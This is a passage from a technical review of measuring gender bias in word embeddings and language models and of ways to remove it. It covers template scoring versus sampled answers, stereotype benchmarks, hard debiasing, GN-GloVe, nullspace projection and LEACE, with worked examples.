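| Test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Distance from equal shares | Distance from US shares |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences (halved KL divergence) | 0.0008 | 0.118 |
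| Direct question (mean absolute error) | 0.356 | 0.131 |
| Short stories (mean absolute error) | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities of "male" and "female" as the first word (mean absolute error) | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The first row comes from Shrestha and Srinivasan and the others from Jiang and colleagues. The difference in units cannot explain the conflict. A halved KL divergence of 0.0008 corresponds to a typical split of about 53 to 47, while an error of 0.356 means that about 86 of 100 answers named the same gender for an average occupation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the same conflict as Llama. It scored 0.002 against equal shares on the template sentences, but its answers to the direct question were 0.306 away from an even split.

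A likely explanation is how the template method handles sentence length. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each token has its own loss. The loss of a sentence can mean either the total over its tokens or the average per token. For example, "My sister works as a nurse." and "My brother works as a nurse." have seven tokens each if the full stop counts as one. If the sister's sentence has an average loss 0.1 nats lower, the averaged losses give a split of about 52 to 48, since exp(0.1) is about 1.1. But its total loss is 0.7 nats lower, and exp(0.7) is about 2, so the model actually assigns it about twice the probability of the brother's sentence, a split of 67 to 33.

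Averaging over n tokens replaces the ratio of the two probabilities with its nth root, so the model appears more balanced on longer sentences.

Shrestha and Srinivasan do not state whether they averaged the loss over tokens, but they probably did. They used the Hugging Face library, whose standard loss for these models is an average over tokens. They also write that their sentence loss reflects the model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text and is calculated from the average loss.

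The idea of using sentence loss comes from *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023), which tested whether models use a person's stated pronouns. In that test, the pronoun with the lowest loss counted as the model's answer. If two sentences have the same number of tokens, the one with the lower total loss also has the lower average loss, so the choice between total and average loss made little difference there. The choice makes a large difference when the losses are converted into shares.

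Averaging could account for most of the disagreement. Shrestha and Srinivasan's test sentences were longer than the example above, at about nine to twelve tokens for a short job title such as *nurse*. Undoing the averaging for sentences of that length turns a split of 53 to 47 into something between 75 to 25 and 80 to 20. That is much closer to the 86 to 14 split in the sampled answers, though still less skewed. The calculation is rough because it treats the average split as if it applied to every sentence. Scoring the same sentences with both total and average loss would test the explanation directly.

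Other differences between the studies probably contributed. Shrestha and Srinivasan used a compressed version of the model and typed everything in lower case. The two groups also tested different occupations, 45 in one study and 14 in the other. The question "What is the gender of the nurse?" asks for a guess about a person nobody has described, so a model might name the more common gender nearly every time and still write more varied stories.

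The stories, however, were no closer to an even split than the answers were. The sampled texts are more direct evidence of what users will see, and they show strong gender associations. The near-zero template score is a poor reason to conclude that the model needs no adjustment toward equal shares.

Jiang and colleagues' results give less support to the claim that the model matches reality. The model's answers to the question were clearly closer to US shares than to equal shares, but its first-word probabilities were almost midway between the two.

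### Sensitivity to word lists and templates

All of these measures depend on words that someone chose. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked ten pairs of words that could define gender in an embedding. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and tested whether each was closer to the correct word in the pair. The test was correct for 93% of the words with *herself* and *himself*, but only 75% with *Mary* and *John*. The word *male* was on the female side of the gender direction, though less far along it than *female*. They speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the reason. They combined several pairs because a measure based on only one can reflect peculiarities of those two words.

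The gendered words in templates also carry meanings besides gender. Nine of Shrestha and Srinivasan's 11 pairs are relatives or partners, and two of those nine are grandparents. A model may well assign a lower probability to "My grandfather started a career as a software developer" than to the same sentence about a son, whatever it associates with men. Matched pairs cancel some of this effect, since *grandmother* implies a similar age, but the score still describes developers' families as much as developers.

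The scores can also differ between sets of sentences. Shrestha and Srinivasan used three templates while tuning their method and three others for the final test, with different occupations in each set. Before any retraining, BERT-large's divergence from US shares in mostly female occupations was 0.033 in the first set and 0.075 in the second. Some of that increase may come from the occupations, so it is an upper limit on the effect of the wording. Even so, a modest improvement measured on one set could be smaller than the difference between two sets.

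Hossain and colleagues told each model a person's pronouns either in a full sentence or in brackets after the name. Models used *they* correctly 41% of the time with the brackets, compared with 27% with the full sentence. But their accuracy with newer pronouns such as *xe* was lower with the brackets, at 5.9% compared with 9.5%. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment shows why a test should include several phrasings and report how much the results vary.

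It also reveals a gap in the other measures. A test that compares only female words with male ones can give a perfect score to a model that never uses singular *they*. Averaged over both formats, the models handled *he* and *she* correctly 76% of the time and *they* 34%.

### Stereotype benchmarks

Developers who don't want to write their own tests often use a ready-made benchmark. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both from 2020, consist largely of pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. A pair might contrast "Women can't read maps" with "Men can't read maps". In CrowS-Pairs, the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50%.

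This score measures how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence, but not how strongly. A model that slightly prefers the stereotype in every pair gets 100%, the worst possible result, as does one that overwhelmingly prefers it. A model with strong stereotypes on half the topics and equally strong opposite preferences on the rest would score a perfect 50%.

The test sentences are a further problem. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowd workers checked samples from both benchmarks and confirmed 80% of the examples from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of those from StereoSet. The paper uses this comparison to argue that its own benchmark is more reliable, but even its own figure leaves a fifth of the examples in doubt.

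*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) criticizes both datasets more harshly, saying they contain considerable noise. Blodgett and colleagues had already pointed out this problem, and the paper follows their guidelines to clean the data before using it. One fault is that CrowS-Pairs separates pairs about stereotypes from pairs about "anti-stereotypes", but the two kinds often express the same idea with the roles of the sentences reversed, so the labels do not mark a real difference in content.

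Noisy sentence pairs make a score near 50% ambiguous. The model may be balanced, or the sentences may be so muddled that its preferences between them are close to random. Better sentences would reduce that ambiguity, but the benchmarks still could not represent a target such as 92% women among dental assistants.

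## Removing the gender direction from word vectors

The best-known way to change the gender associations in an embedding comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Their algorithm edits finished vectors, so it doesn't require retraining the model or access to the training text. It aims to make neutral words independent of gender, so that *nurse* and *surgeon* are each as close to *he* as to *she*. The main version, hard debiasing, sets the gender component of neutral words to zero and makes pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* equally distant from every neutral word.

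### Finding the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender direction with the ten word pairs they had checked against crowd workers' words: *she–he*, *her–his*, *woman–man*, *Mary–John*, *herself–himself*, *daughter–son*, *mother–father*, *gal–guy*, *girl–boy* and *female–male*.

If the words in each pair differed only in gender, all ten differences would point the same way. In practice they only roughly agree, partly because words such as *man* have other meanings. To find the line they have most in common, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For each pair Dᵢ, they subtracted the midpoint μᵢ from both words, which leaves two opposite vectors. They combined these into one matrix,

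C = Σᵢ Σ (w − μᵢ)ᵀ(w − μᵢ) / |Dᵢ|,

where the inner sum runs over the words w in the pair and |Dᵢ| is the number of words, here two. The gender direction g is the first principal component of C, the unit vector along which the pairs are most spread out. Any word vector w then splits into a gender component and a remainder:

w_g = (w · g) g and w_⊥ = w − w_g.

The method also works with several components, but Bolukbasi and colleagues used one because it accounted for far more of the variation than any other. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from an open-source toolkit for auditing bias, repeats the calculation on the Google News embedding and finds that the first component accounts for 61% of the variation and the next for 13%. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) uses a longer list of pairs and reports about 48% for the first component. A single direction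 therefore captures a large part of the difference between the words in these pairs, but far from all of it.

### Which words may stay gendered

Gendered words such as *queen* are much rarer than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed only the words that should keep their gender component. They searched the dictionary WordNet for definitions containing words such as *female*, *man* or *daughter*, and went through the results by hand. This left 218 of the 26,377 words in their main vocabulary, and they treated the rest as neutral.

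Bolukbasi and colleagues had web search in mind and treated doubtful words as neutral. They classed *vest* as neutral even though WordNet defines it as a men's undergarment. The disputed word *rabbi* is also missing from their list of 218 gender-specific words, so the procedure treats it as neutral. The list does include *beard* and *estrogen*, although they mention exceptions to both, and several jobs, including *maid*, *handyman* and *ballerina*.

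For some words, neither keeping nor removing the gender component is right. *Nursing* can mean a profession open to anyone or breastfeeding a baby, and an embedding has only one vector for both. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended adapting the list to each application.

The full Google News embedding has 3 million words and phrases, too many to sort by hand, so Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the 218 words and used it to extend the list to 6,449. The classifier was about 95% accurate when gendered and neutral words counted equally. But fewer than 1% of the words in the main vocabulary are gendered, so even a low error rate among neutral words produces many false exemptions. The classifier's F-score, which reflects both missed gendered words and false exemptions, was only 0.63.

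Such mistakes affect the finished embedding. In the Responsibly example, *teenager* kept its gender component because the classifier labelled it as gendered, while *serviceman* lost its own. The list also varies between versions, and the one Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code has 1,441 words.

### Neutralize and equalize

The neutralize step removes the gender component from each neutral word and rescales the result to length 1:

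w → (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖.

The equalize step deals with pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. It takes the average μ of the two vectors and removes its gender component, which gives ν = μ − μ_g. Each word in the pair then becomes

w → ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖.

Both words now have the same coordinates except along g, where they are equally far from zero on opposite sides. The square root is that distance, chosen so that each vector has length 1.

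Take an embedding with three numbers per word, and let the first be gender, with positive values for female:

- *grandmother* = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- *grandfather* = (−0.28, 0.96, 0)
- *babysit* = (0.48, 0.6, 0.64)

The vectors for *babysit*, *grandmother* and *grandfather* all have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. *Babysit* has a similarity of 0.77 to *grandmother* and 0.44 to *grandfather*.

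Neutralizing *babysit* sets its first number to zero. The remaining vector (0, 0.6, 0.64) has length 0.877, and dividing by this length gives (0, 0.684, 0.730). *Babysit* is now closer to *grandfather* (0.66) than to *grandmother* (0.55), because *grandfather* has the larger second number. Removing the gender component only from neutral words can therefore reverse an association.

Equalizing fixes this. The average of the two grandparents is (0.16, 0.88, 0), so ν is (0, 0.88, 0), and the square root, √(1 − 0.7744), is 0.475. *Grandmother* becomes (0.475, 0.88, 0) and *grandfather* becomes (−0.475, 0.88, 0).

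| | *babysit* and *grandmother* | *babysit* and *grandfather* |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| After neutralizing | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| After equalizing as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The same holds for every neutral word and every equalized pair. The two words in a pair differ only along g, and the neutral word has no component along g, so it is equally similar to both.

Equalizing also tends to push the words in a pair further apart along g. In Responsibly's example using the Google News embedding, *grandmother* moves from 0.21 to 0.37 and *grandfather* from −0.17 to −0.37. This happens because averaging the other coordinates shortens the vectors, and equalizing restores the lost length along g.

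Without subtracting μ_g, pairs such as *male* and *female*, which both start on the female side, would end up with identical vectors. But the subtraction can also put words on the wrong side. *Husbands* starts at 0.26 and *wives* at only 0.08, perhaps because writers often mention husbands when writing about women. After equalizing, *husbands* is at 0.40 and *wives* is at −0.40, on the male side. The same reversal appears in Bolukbasi and colleagues' results, where the debiased embedding pairs *she* with *husbands* and *he* with *wives*. Seven of the ten crowd workers still rated that analogy as appropriate.

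### Soft debiasing and the verb "to grandfather"

Equalizing removes every difference between two words except gender, including useful ones. For example, *grandfather* is also a verb, and Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to the same phrase with *grandmother*. Equalizing makes the two words equally distant from *regulation*, so their vectors no longer help distinguish the phrases.

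They offered soft debiasing as a compromise. It replaces both steps with a single matrix T that transforms every vector in the embedding. The best T is the one that minimizes

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖².

W contains all the word vectors, N contains the neutral ones, and B is the gender direction. The double bars mean adding up the squares of all the entries. The first term measures how much the similarities between words change, and the second measures how much of the gender component remains in the neutral words. The number λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0 the best choice is to change nothing, while a very large λ removes the gender component from the neutral words completely, as neutralizing does. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

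In an earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this method. They asked crowd workers for words likely to reflect gender stereotypes, such as *manager*, and received 438. They fitted the matrix T with 350 of these words and tested it on the other 88. The variance of the test words along the line from *he* to *she* fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while that of randomly chosen background words hardly changed (0.005 to 0.0055). The effect therefore extended to stereotyped words that had not been used to fit T. In the later comparison, however, soft debiasing reduced stereotyped analogies less than hard debiasing did.

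### Fewer stereotyped analogies

To test hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their crowd test of 150 *she–he* analogies on the edited embedding. The share that a majority of workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% (29 analogies) to 6% (9 analogies). They define a majority as five of ten workers, but their published ratings match these figures only with a threshold of six. With a threshold of five, the number falls from 38 to 13, about the same proportional drop.

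The algorithm almost guarantees this result, which makes it less impressive than it looks. The analogy generator scores pairs of words by how closely their difference matches the direction of *she* minus *he*. After equalizing, *she* minus *he* lies exactly along g. Two neutralized words, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*, have no component along g, so the pair scores zero and drops out of the ranking. Only pairs with at least one word exempt from neutralizing can score well. All nine analogies that still counted as stereotyped contain a word from the list of 218, including *hostess–bartender*, *maid–housekeeper* and *salesperson–salesman*. The test shows that the edit worked along the direction it targeted, but it can't detect stereotypes elsewhere in the vectors.

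Bolukbasi and colleagues also report that "he is to doctor as she is to what?" returned *nurse* before the change and *physician* afterwards. The problem that Nissim and colleagues identified applies here too, because the code could not return *doctor* in either case. Nissim and colleagues also found that the generator's answers depend on its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the original settings produce *midwife*. A slightly stricter limit on how far apart the two words may be produces *nurse*, and a still stricter one produces *doctors*. Doubling the vocabulary from 50,000 to 100,000 words produces *gynecologist*, which ranks 51,839th by frequency and so was just outside the smaller vocabulary. The 19% therefore depends partly on the settings, although the before-and-after comparison is fair if the settings stay the same.

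Debiasing barely changed the scores on standard benchmarks. On two tests that compare the embedding's similarities with human ratings, the scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. Accuracy on a general analogy test stayed at 57.0%. This is plausible because a neutral word loses only one of its 300 dimensions. But losing a rare meaning, such as that of the verb *to grandfather*, would hardly affect the scores on such broad tests.

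### Softball and football

Bolukbasi and colleagues call it indirect bias when gender brings two neutral words together, as with *receptionist* and *softball*. Their formula for gender's share of the similarity is

β(w, v) = (w · v − (w_⊥ · v_⊥) / (‖w_⊥‖ ‖v_⊥‖)) / (w · v).

The fraction inside the brackets is the similarity that remains after removing gender from both words. If two words have nothing in common except a lean toward women, the fraction is 0 and β is 1, or 100%.

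As an example, they ranked all occupations along the line from *softball* to *football*. The table shows the five occupations at each end, with β for the original embedding in brackets.

| Softball end, before | Softball end, after | Football end, before | Football end, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher (−1%) | pitcher | footballer (2%) | footballer |
| bookkeeper (20%) | infielder | businessman (31%) | cleric |
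| receptionist (67%) | major leaguer | pundit (10%) | vice chancellor |
| registered nurse (29%) | bookkeeper | maestro (42%) | lecturer |
| waitress (35%) | investigator | cleric (2%) | midfielder |

*Receptionist* and *waitress* moved down the softball list and baseball terms replaced them, while *pitcher* and *footballer* did not move, as one would hope.

Other results are harder to interpret. *Vice chancellor* and *lecturer* may be close to *football* because British newspapers use all three words often and seldom mention softball. *Bookkeeper* remained near *softball*, although bookkeepers have no obvious connection to the sport. Its β of 20% means only that a fifth of the similarity came from the direction g. The rest could reflect gender in other dimensions. Kresin and colleagues found that removing g left the associations measured by WEAT largely in place. Bolukbasi and colleagues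 had no independent measure of how much of an association is due to gender, so they presented the lists only as promising examples.

### Projecting every word

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, avoid the list of exempt words by removing the gender component from every word, including *queen* and *grandfather*. They report that this reduces bias more than hard debiasing does. Their method also skips the equalize step, so it keeps differences between *grandfather* and *grandmother* that lie outside g. The other sense of *grandfather*, to exempt someone from a rule, is therefore more likely to survive.

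Removing the gender direction from every word vector also removes the gender component of *queen*. Dev and Phillips thought this might not be a problem, but also tested versions that remove only part of the component from some words. A search engine may work well without the information that queens are women, but a translation program may not.

Dev and Phillips also found the gender direction by subtracting the average vector of ten common male names from that of ten common female names. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the direction from pairs such as *he* and *she*. Names are convenient for other attributes, such as ethnicity, that have few matched pairs of words. But they also carry associations with age and nationality, which the projection may remove along with gender.

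Projection is still used for language models. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python toolkit, applies the same subtraction to a model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text.

### Confining gender to one coordinate

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) raises two objections to hard debiasing. Any mistake by the classifier carries over into the finished vectors, and removing gender entirely discards information that medicine and social science may need. The paper proposes GN-GloVe, a version of the GloVe embedding that keeps gender in a single coordinate from the start of training, so users can keep or drop that coordinate.

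The training minimizes a sum of three terms,

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E.

J_G is the usual GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the logarithms of how often words occur together. J_D falls as words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition move apart on the reserved coordinate. J_E penalizes any gender component that neutral words have outside the reserved coordinate. It is the sum of (v · wᵃ)² over the neutral words, where wᵃ is a word's vector without the reserved coordinate and v is the average difference between paired male and female words in the remaining coordinates. Zhao and colleagues set the weights on J_D and J_E to 0.8 and recalculated v at the start of each pass through the data.

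GN-GloVe needs no classifier, but someone still has to judge which words are neutral. Zhao and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words by their WordNet definitions, so WordNet's editors in effect made many of those judgements.

In one test, the program picked the pair most like *he–she* from four options: a pair gendered by definition, such as *waiter–waitress*, a stereotyped pair, such as *doctor–nurse*, and two unrelated pairs. Ordinary GloVe picked the stereotyped pair 10.9% of the time, hard-debiased GloVe 6.4% and GN-GloVe 1.4%. GN-GloVe had an advantage, because its training had used 20 of the 22 definitional pairs as examples. On the 40 questions with the other two pairs, it still picked the stereotype least often, at 15%, compared with 20% for ordinary GloVe and 27.5% for the hard-debiased version, but results from two word pairs are weak evidence.

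Occupations also kept more of their gender component in GN-GloVe than after hard debiasing. The component's average size was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. Scores on most word-similarity tests rose slightly, while accuracy on the two analogy tests fell by about two percentage points.

GN-GloVe's main practical drawback is that it requires training a new embedding, which *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) describes as difficult and expensive for a large body of text. In contrast, Responsibly neutralized 3 million vectors in about two minutes using hard debiasing. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) called it unclear whether either method could be extended to languages such as Spanish, in which nearly every noun is masculine or feminine.

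### Adjusting the strength by word group

Japanese has no grammatical gender, so it avoids that difficulty. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, worked with vectors trained on Japanese Wikipedia and gave hard debiasing an adjustable strength θ:

w → w − θ w_g.

Setting θ = 0 changes nothing, and setting θ = 1 removes the whole gender component. With θ = 0.7, the first number in the vector for *babysit* in the earlier example would fall from 0.48 to 0.144. Sugino and Itoh set θ separately for nouns in politics, science, business, sports and entertainment.

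To see how far the edit changed a word's meaning, Sugino and Itoh found the word whose original vector was closest to each edited vector, then checked whether a BERT-based classifier put that word in the right category. Accuracy was 94.9% before debiasing and 85.5% after full debiasing, with the largest losses in politics and science. For politics, accuracy barely changed as θ rose from 0.1 to 0.7. Giving equal weight to accuracy and bias reduction, they chose a θ of 0.7 for politics and business, 0.8 for science, and 0.9 for sports and entertainment. With these values, overall accuracy was 93.3%.

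Some improvement over full debiasing is expected, because these settings leave 10% to 30% of the gender component in place. The useful finding is that the same debiasing strength damages some groups of words more than others. Sugino and Itoh wanted users to adjust the settings interactively while viewing charts of the results, but the process was too slow and they had not built the interface.

The adjustable strength θ only scales down the gender lean a word already has. It can't strengthen a lean that is too weak or reverse one that points the wrong way, so it can't generally match targets other than independence, such as official job shares. There is also no agreed way to convert a gender component to a percentage, so a developer who wants the embedding to represent dental assistants as 92% female could not derive the right θ from that figure.

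## What projection leaves behind, and how to erase gender information more fully

Hard debiasing makes *nurse* exactly as similar to *he* as to *she*, but it leaves the rest of the vector almost unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that a program could usually still work out from the debiased vectors which words had originally leaned toward women. Researchers have since tried to repair the method and have developed others that remove more of the gender information.

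### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg examined the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, the embedding that Zhao and colleagues trained to keep gender in one coordinate. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*, and labelled each remaining word male or female according to which end of the *he–she* direction it leaned toward in the ordinary version of the embedding.

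The clustering test used the 500 most male and 500 most female words. Their debiased vectors were divided into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors, without using the male and female labels. If debiasing had removed the gender information, each group would have been a roughly even mix, but in the hard-debiased embedding the groups matched the labels for 92.5% of the words.

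They also trained a classifier to predict the labels, using 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly gendered words for training and the other 4,000 for testing. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and compared this count with the word's own original lean.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
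| Words whose cluster matches their label | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a word's lean and its neighbours' lean | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The same correlation for occupations only | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows, so both debiased embeddings kept most of the gender information. In association tests, male and female first names still differed significantly in how close they were to career versus family words, mathematics versus arts words, and science versus arts words.

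The clustering figure probably overstates how much stereotyping survived. The words most associated with women included *breastfeeding* and *bra*, and those most associated with men included *training camp* and *journeyman*. An algorithm could separate many of these words by topic, and few people would want to remove an embedding's association between breastfeeding and women.

Even so, the results support Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry. A company might train a program on its past hiring decisions, in which men did better. The program could learn to give lower scores to words associated with women and then generalize to other such words, without ever using *she* or a first name. The classifier test shows that the debiased vectors still make this generalization easy.

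### Why *nurse* and *receptionist* stay neighbours

Gender usually accounts for only a small part of the similarity between two related words. Suppose the vectors for *nurse* and *receptionist* have length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.60 and a gender component of 0.2 each. The gender components contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the similarity. Removing them leaves 0.56, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 gives

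0.56 / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.58.

After projection, the words are almost as close as before. By contrast, *receptionist* and *softball* in Bolukbasi and colleagues' example lost two thirds of their similarity because they had little in common apart from gender.

The same calculation applies to nearly every pair of related words, so whole neighbourhoods stay together after projection. In Gonen and Goldberg's example, *nurse* is no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Those words were also associated with women before projection, so a word's neighbours still indicate its original gender association. The gender direction measures that association well, but the other dimensions also encode it.

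### Repairing the projection

The failure may occur because hard debiasing removes a slightly wrong direction. Common and rare words tend to occupy different regions of an embedding, regardless of meaning. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that this distorts the gender direction. To check, they retrained GloVe on a corpus in which sentences containing *boy* appeared more often. The length of the difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*.

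Their method looks for a direction related to word frequency and removes it before hard debiasing. It tests each of the directions along which the vectors vary most by removing it, applying hard debiasing and repeating Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on the 500 most male and 500 most female words. It then keeps the removal that gives the lowest clustering accuracy.

In GloVe, the accuracy on these words was 100% originally, 62.1% after hard debiasing and 55.5% after Double-Hard Debias. In word2vec, the figures were 99.3%, 74.3% and 52.3%. The Double-Hard Debias figures look close to chance, but Wang and colleagues chose the direction because it lowered this score. Their result for ordinary hard debiasing of word2vec is also far below Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5%, so the score seems to depend heavily on the word lists and the details of the procedure.

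Tests not used to choose the direction gave mixed results. The effect size for the association of male and female names with career and family words fell from 1.81 to 1.55 with hard debiasing and only to 1.53 with the extra step. Wang and colleagues also tested the vectors in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With the original vectors, the program scored 29.0 points higher on one set of sentences when the pronoun fitted the occupational stereotype than when it did not. Hard debiasing cut that gap to 19.7 points and Double-Hard Debias cut it to 7.7. Removing the ordinary gender direction from every word, including words such as *queen*, cut it to 10.4, so the frequency step may account for only part of the improvement.

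Another possibility is that gender does not lie along a straight line. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this with kernels, functions that in effect map the vectors into a larger space where a curved pattern can become straight. They debiased the vectors in that space and then repeated the classifier test.

Linear removal lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97.4% to 70.2% for word2vec and from 97.8% to 75.7% for GloVe. The radial basis function kernel, a common nonlinear alternative, lowered it to 71.6% for word2vec and 75.4% for GloVe. One other kernel did much worse on GloVe, leaving accuracy at 91.4%. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the bias, though they cautioned that another nonlinear technique might work better.

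Their experiment shows that curvature was probably not the main problem. But a linear subspace found from a few word pairs may still miss some gender information, since a classifier that is right 70% of the time is well above chance.

In 2026, Kresin and colleagues tried removing more directions from GloVe, word2vec and FastText, a relative of word2vec that also learns from parts of words. They computed the principal components of the differences between gendered pairs and removed them cumulatively. The first five components accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among the pairs, and the first ten for more than 93%.

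Removing the first component reduced the average gender component of neutral words almost to zero. This is nearly guaranteed, because the first component is the gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Removing more components also moved the vectors steadily further from their original positions, and words generally kept fewer of their original neighbours.

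The later components may have little to do with gender in general. A list of word pairs can vary in no more directions than it has pairs, so components after the first few increasingly reflect peculiarities of individual pairs, such as the use of *grandfather* as a verb. Removing those components damages the embedding without affecting the associations that WEAT detects.

### Iterative nullspace projection

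A program can also find the directions to remove from the data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, a method of concept erasure. Concept erasure means editing vectors so that a classifier can no longer read a given attribute from them. The procedure is:

1. Label a set of vectors, for example as male or female.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. It multiplies each vector by a list of weights w and compares the result with a threshold.
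3. Remove the component along w from every vector: x → x − (x · w)w / ‖w‖².
4. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and remove its direction too.
5. Stop when no linear classifier does better than guessing.

The method is named for its third step, which projects every vector into the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors whose product with w is zero. One round is rarely enough because other combinations of dimensions also predict gender.

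Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of projection to GloVe, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, whereas removing ten directions defined by pairs such as *she–he* and *mother–father* left it at 80.7%. This comparison suggests that choosing directions by hand was a large part of hard debiasing's problem.

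The method also broke up Gonen and Goldberg's clusters and made the three associations with first names statistically insignificant. It had much less effect on neighbourhoods. Among occupations, the correlation between a word's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A small neural network, which can combine the dimensions nonlinearly, still identified a word's gender 85.0% of the time.

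Repeated projection also removes more than it needs to. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected only once, along the difference between the average male vector and the average female one, and obtained comparable protection against linear classifiers. Randomly chosen words kept more of their original neighbours than after 35 rounds of the iterative method, although the iterative method did better on WEAT.

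### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one projection can be enough. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector:

E[x | female] = E[x | male].

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers plus a constant, so its average score for female words equals its score for the average female vector. If the average male and female vectors are the same, both groups get the same average score. Individual scores can still vary, but this variation does not reduce the expected loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. The proof covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimizes.

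Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so while changing the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and the dimensions are uncorrelated. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The program then subtracts that part from the original vector.

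With only two groups, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d),

where d is the difference between the two group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the idea with four points in two dimensions, which can stand for four words. The first coordinate is 1 for medical words and −1 for sports words. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 for words that lean female, or minus 1 for words that lean male.

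| Word | Original vector | Second number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| surgeon | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| cheerleader | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| quarterback | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The female average is (0, 1) and the male average is (0, −1), so d is (0, 2). Projecting out d sets the second number to zero. This makes the averages equal, but it also removes the information about medicine and sport that the second number held. The average squared change is 2.

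For these four points, Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the LEACE formula subtracts (0, x₂ − x₁) from each vector. This removes exactly the gender part of the second number and makes it equal to the first. The average squared change is only 1. In both versions, *nurse* and *surgeon* end up identical because only gender distinguished them in this tiny embedding.

Belrose and colleagues also tried LEACE on BERT's vectors for short online biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict the subject's gender no better than chance. They then measured how accurately another classifier predicted the subject's profession, and how much more often it recognized, say, a female nurse as a nurse than a male one. Across professions, the typical gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

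But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. Ravfogel and colleagues reported a gap of 0.095 on a similar test with BERT, but with a larger loss of accuracy, from 80.9% to 75.2%. Their version used 300 linear classifiers, each trained on the biographies from a single profession, which may explain both the smaller gap and the larger loss.

### What linear erasure can miss

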